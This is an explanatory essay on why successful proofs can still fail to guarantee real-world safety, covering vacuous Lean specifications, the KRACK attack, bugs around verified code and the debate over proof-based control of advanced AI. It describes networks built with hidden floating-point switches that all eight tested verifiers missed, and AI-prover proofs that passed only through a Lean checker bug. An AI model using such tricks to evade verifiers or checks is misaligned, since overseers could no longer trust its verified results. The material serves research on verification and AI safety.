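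If the factory tests 300 randomly chosen motors and all have strengths below 1.4, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the proportion of the other motors with strengths of 1.4 or more. Measuring every motor removes the uncertainty from sampling. If the gauge is accurate to within 0.02, the factory should reject any motor that reads 1.38 or more, because its true strength could be 1.4.

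A motor's strength may also change with wear, so a monitor like the one for the taxiing aircraft could calculate g at every step as the distance moved divided by the distance commanded. If the result is 1.4 or more, the monitor switches permanently to k = 1, which works for every strength between 0 and 2. Suppose the strength rises to 1.5 when the error is 1. The next step makes the error −8/7, the monitor switches, and the following step brings the error to 4/7. As long as g stays in the range from 0.5 up to 2, the error therefore grows in at most one step. This guarantee is weaker than the original claim, but it relies on a much weaker assumption.

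Some monitors have to predict whether a requirement will hold, and their predictions can be wrong. Wan and colleagues describe *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to add a safety margin. Suppose a robot's gripper must close within 0.25 metres of a table. The engineer compares predictions with what happened in 99 earlier runs and takes the 95th smallest error, say 0.09 metres, as the margin. The monitor raises an alarm if the predicted distance plus 0.09 is more than 0.25, so it accepts a prediction of 0.12 metres but not one of 0.20. If the new run is like the earlier ones, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the error is within the margin. This guarantee again fails if conditions change, for example because someone moves the camera.

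The statistical limits of testing also apply to a proof's assumptions. If the only evidence for an assumption is that it held for 3,000 hours of tests, one can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 hours. The proof can't guarantee a lower failure rate than that, and showing a rate of one in a billion hours would again take three billion hours of tests. It is therefore better to rely on assumptions that someone can check in every case, or that another part of the design enforces, like B ≤ C in AlphaDev's sorting program.

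## What can still be wrong after a proof succeeds?

A successful proof shows that a claim follows from its assumptions in a model. People can learn about a real system from it only if several other conditions hold, and each of these has failed in practice. The claim has to mean what people intended, and the model has to include everything that matters. The checker and the software around the proved part have to work, and the system in use has to be the one the proof describes.

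### A claim about nothing

Suppose the engineer with the tuned motor wants to add the assumption g < 1.4 but types g < 0.14. The specification already requires g to be at least 0.5, so no motor satisfies both conditions. The SMT solver searches for a case in which the assumptions hold and the error fails to shrink, finds none, and reports a proof. It would also prove that the error doubles at every step, because any claim is *vacuously true* when no case satisfies its assumptions.

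Engineers can check for contradictory assumptions by asking the solver for any case that satisfies all of them. With the correct limit, the solver might return g = 1, but with the mistyped one it reports that no such case exists.

A similar mistake appeared in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems for testing how well AI systems write Lean proofs. One problem concerned the smallest shift N after which a sequence repeats. The formal version required that the sequence not repeat after any shift smaller than N. But the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and every sequence matches itself after a shift of 0, so no positive N meets the condition. A prover could finish the proof in a few steps without doing any combinatorics.

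*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes this case in an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks. The audit covered 13 versions, counting revised copies, with about 10,000 problems in total. Automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings, and machine-checked results confirmed 398 of them, for example with a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict each other. The rest are warnings, some of them false alarms, and the same defect can appear in several versions, so these figures do not give an error rate.

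Many of the warnings concern Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Lean defines division by zero as 0, and for natural numbers it defines 2 − 3 as 0. The formula (a − b) + b = a is therefore false for natural numbers when a = 2 and b = 3, because the left side is 3. Such defects can distort a benchmark by making some problems vacuous, and so too easy, or false, and so impossible to prove.

Some missing assumptions are not needed, though. One of the audit's examples is a linear algebra exercise whose formal version omits the textbook's condition that a space is finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the condition essential, but the result also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms.

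### Trying to prove too much

The LeBrun–Salamon conjecture states that all curved spaces of a certain kind belong to a known list, the Wolf spaces. *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56* (Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues, 2026) supports its proof with about 240,000 lines of Lean. Lean's library lacks much of the geometry needed, so the formal theorem assumes up to 17 results from the literature. The theorem could be vacuous, either because one of those results is false as written in Lean or because no space satisfies the formal definition.

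At an earlier stage there were 48 such assumptions. The researchers gave an agent based on GPT-6 Astra several hours to refute one of the assumptions or prove the next case of the conjecture, which they believed was out of reach. Contradictory assumptions imply everything, so a proof of the next case would have been a warning sign. The agent found no such proof, but it discovered that two of the assumptions were wrong. One faithfully copied a false statement in the literature, and the other did not match its source. The researchers corrected both and then removed most of the assumptions by proving them in Lean.

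A search that finds no contradictions does not prove that none exist. Constructing a single Wolf space in Lean would prove that the definitions can be satisfied, but the researchers have not yet done so. Their code also adds about 500 definitions to Lean's library, and they estimate that 40 to 50 would take significant work to verify. They conclude that the Lean code is strong evidence for their theorem but does not replace their own checking.

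Even when the formal claim is right, the argument people have read may be wrong. van Doorn, Li and Tang (2026), in *Optimal Bounds for an Erdős Problem on Matching Integers to Distinct Multiples*, started from a proof by GPT-5.4 Pro, which an AI system called Aristotle translated into Lean. They noticed only afterwards that one step of the original proof was false. They had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics to discover that Aristotle had replaced the step with one that worked.

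### Two secure parts of a Wi-Fi connection

When a device joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a key. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) describes a 2005 analysis that found this handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker alters or replays messages. Separate proofs showed that the encryption is secure as long as a number called a *nonce* never repeats under the same key.

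The device uses the key and the nonce to generate random-looking bits, then combines them with the message. Where the random bit is 1, it flips the message bit. Suppose it uses the random bits 1011 for two messages:

0110 becomes 1101

1100 becomes 0111

The two encrypted messages differ in the first and third bits, and so do the originals. An attacker who can guess that the first message is 0110 can flip those two bits to read the second, 1100, without the key.

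In 2017 the security researchers Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found the key reinstallation attack (KRACK), which makes nonces repeat. When a device receives the third message of the handshake, it sends the fourth and then installs the new key. If the fourth message gets lost, the access point resends the third. Many devices then installed the same key again, which reset the nonce to its starting value. An attacker could cause this by blocking the fourth message.

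The key reinstallation attack does not contradict the handshake proof or the encryption proof. According to *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, the key stays private and the attacker cannot impersonate the device or the access point during the handshake, as the handshake proof established. But that proof did not model when a device should install the key. The encryption proof therefore relied on an assumption that no other part of the system enforced, unlike the assumption B ≤ C in AlphaDev's sorting program.

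*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presents the first model of WPA2 detailed enough to reveal the KRACK attack. It models the handshakes, the encryption and their interactions together, and allows an attacker to exploit repeated nonces. The attack appears in the model when there are no countermeasures, and the paper proves that the keys remain secret with certain countermeasures in place.

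The researchers who built the later model already knew about the KRACK attack, so they knew what the earlier models lacked. Nobody has such guidance for an effect that is still undiscovered, as the effect of temperature on Thompson's evolved circuit once was.

### Bugs around proved code

In a distributed system, several servers hold copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs.

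| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved protocols | 0 | |
| Specification | 2 | It did not guarantee that the system carries out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report an incorrect program as verified |
| Shim layer | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |

The shim layer is the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. One of its bugs allowed old data to return, because the proved algorithm assumed a reliable network but the servers used a method of communication that can lose or duplicate messages. Suppose a client stores "NA" and then replaces it with "Request". Another client reads "Request" and stores "Reply" elsewhere. If the network then delivers a duplicate of the "NA" update, the server applies it again, and a third client can see "Reply" without the request that led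 to it.

The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs. They found none in the verified systems, which is good evidence that the proofs worked, because they found many in records of mature systems without proofs. They did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the checkers.

Fonseca and colleagues built a test suite that focuses on the boundary between proved and unproved code, which is usually only a few hundred lines. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed it after finding those bugs, so it may do less well on new ones.

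Proof assistants can also fail outside their trusted core. Before Lean 4.20.0, a bug in the `apply?` command could make an unfinished proof appear complete, even though the core had not checked it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. The `native_decide` command accepts the result of a compiled program, so the whole compiler must be trusted too. Compiler bugs have allowed false statements to be "proved" in Lean through this command. A newer tool, `comparator`, rechecks proofs using a short list of permitted axioms and rejects `native_decide`.

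### Exact arithmetic with the wrong formula

Some published proofs depend on a program that no proof assistant has checked. Zheng (2026), in *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, examined one such program, which supports work on singularities in the Euler equations. It calculates with exact numbers, so rounding cannot affect it, but Zheng found 11 defects that affect the proof. For example, one test is five times too weak, two blocks of terms never enter a calculation, and one formula has two signs reversed.

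Another defect is using the wrong end of a number's range to bound a product. Suppose a positive number K lies between 2 and 3, and we want an upper bound on K × f. If f = 1, the largest K gives the correct bound, 3. If f = −1, the product lies between −3 and −2, so the smallest K gives the correct bound, −2. A program that always uses the largest K would return −3, which is too low. Exact arithmetic doesn't fix this, because the error comes from the choice of K rather than from rounding.

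The proof appeared in a journal in 2025, and the published version corrects none of the defects. Zheng stresses that the defects do not show the theorem is false, only that the published calculation fails to prove it. Rerunning the program would not have revealed them, since it would repeat the same mistakes. An auditor has to compare the code with the mathematics line by line. Zheng used GPT-5.6 Sol to help with this and confirmed each numerical defect with a separate exact calculation. Another defence is to prove in Lean that the program computes what the theorem requires. The water-wave proof still lacks this step.

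### A network that changes when it is deployed

Verifiers for neural networks usually prove claims about the output in exact arithmetic. In the rounded arithmetic of a real computer, as with GPU kernels, the output can depend on the order of the additions. Take the 64-bit sum

1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³.

Evaluating from left to right gives 2. If the computer instead starts with 2⁵³, each added 1 is lost to rounding, because the next larger number it can store is 2⁵³ + 2. Subtracting 2⁵³ then leaves 0.

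Interval arithmetic does not necessarily catch errors that arise when a program adds numbers in a different order from the verifier. For example, a verifier that adds from left to right can compute a range containing only 2. That range is correct for exact arithmetic, but a program that adds the same numbers in a different order can return 0, which is outside the range.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used sums of this kind as hidden switches in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a GPU with PyTorch, classified 98.11 per cent correctly when it processed the images in batches of ten and 0.11 per cent when it processed them one at a time.

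The researchers then tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, which is part of the tool that won the 2026 verification competition. All eight missed the switch that responds to precision. They also missed the hardest of three switches that respond to order, although that switch caused no errors in the eight environments the researchers tried.

These networks were sabotaged, so the results don't show how often an ordinary verified network fails. Accidental failures are also possible. Szász and colleagues cite separate work in which changing the order of operations was enough to make a network misclassify an input. Earlier attacks by other researchers exploited differences in precision between the verifier and the deployed network, or rounding errors in the verifier's solver.

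One way to account for rounding errors is to fix the precision, rounding rule and order of every operation, and have the verifier follow them exactly. A new GPU, software library or batch size may then require a new proof. Another is to use fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit. Neural model checking avoids the problem because its ranking functions use only whole numbers.

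### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of methods that use proof to control advanced AI systems acting in the physical world. Each method has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the model. The AI system can have any complexity, provided each action passes the check before it takes effect.

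Andrew Dickson objects that such a proof would concern a model and not the world. For example, engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that its design was free of certain internal errors, not that the rover would land safely or that no transistor would fail.

Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on the human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The model would also need detailed measurements of the body's starting state. When researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology, where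 the function of many molecules is still unknown.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it allows everything the real system can do. For instance, the claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature.

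An engineer can prove that the gain k = 1 is safe without knowing the motor's exact strength, because the model includes every strength g from 0.5 to 1.5. But no range of strengths, however wide, covers a motor that responds with a delay. A model can also include so many possibilities that no design passes. If the engineer doesn't know which way the motor turns, and so allows any g from −1 to 1, every gain fails, because a positive k makes the error grow when g = −1 and a negative k makes it grow when g = 1.

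The disagreement is therefore about whether people can build models broad enough to be true and narrow enough to allow a useful proof. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the idea "risible" for anything non-trivial. No example in this dispute settles the matter for a system as complex as a human body. For DNA, supporters have suggested the narrower claim that a synthesis machine makes only sequences on an approved list. This is much easier to specify, but biologists still have to decide what belongs on the list.

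Dickson's other criticism is that supporters promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe says this misdescribes the proposal, because a safety specification may itself contain probabilities. Ammann likewise distinguishes between proving that something never happens and proving that its probability is at most 1 per cent. Dickson thinks rough estimates of failure rates are a much more reasonable aim, but a proved limit of 1 per cent is stronger than an estimate because it holds for every case the model allows, although it still depends on the model being accurate.

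Ammann also proposes monitors that compare the world with the model and switch to a cautious backup if the two disagree. The same commenter supports monitors but argues that they would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This is true only of an unconditional guarantee. The motor's monitor is useful because the proof assumes g < 1.4, and wear may make that assumption false. A monitor must detect the problem while the backup can still prevent harm, and Ammann acknowledges that how far ahead such guarantees can reach is an open question.

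Even with a good model, the deployed machine may differ from the one in the proof. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the DNA machine on the bench has no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Finding out would take repeated physical inspections, and for an AI system used over the internet, inspectors would need access to the company's computers. Checking the proof, which supporters say anyone could do independently, would not show whether the machine matches it.

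Both sides make substantial concessions. Ammann claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it will certainly succeed or would remove all the risks of AI. Dickson expects formal verification to make cars, drones and critical software safer, and Hatfield-Dodds favours verified software but does not regard it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

Ammann and Dickson differ most on how much AI will help. Ammann expects it to speed up both the modelling and the proofs. Dickson accepted that it would probably help with proofs, but saw little sign that it would soon help with models of the physical world. The LeBrun–Salamon project supports the optimists about proofs, since AI agents wrote an amount of Lean code that would once have taken people years. The team still could not rule out that its definitions describe nothing, even though it was working in pure mathematics,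 which needs no measurements.
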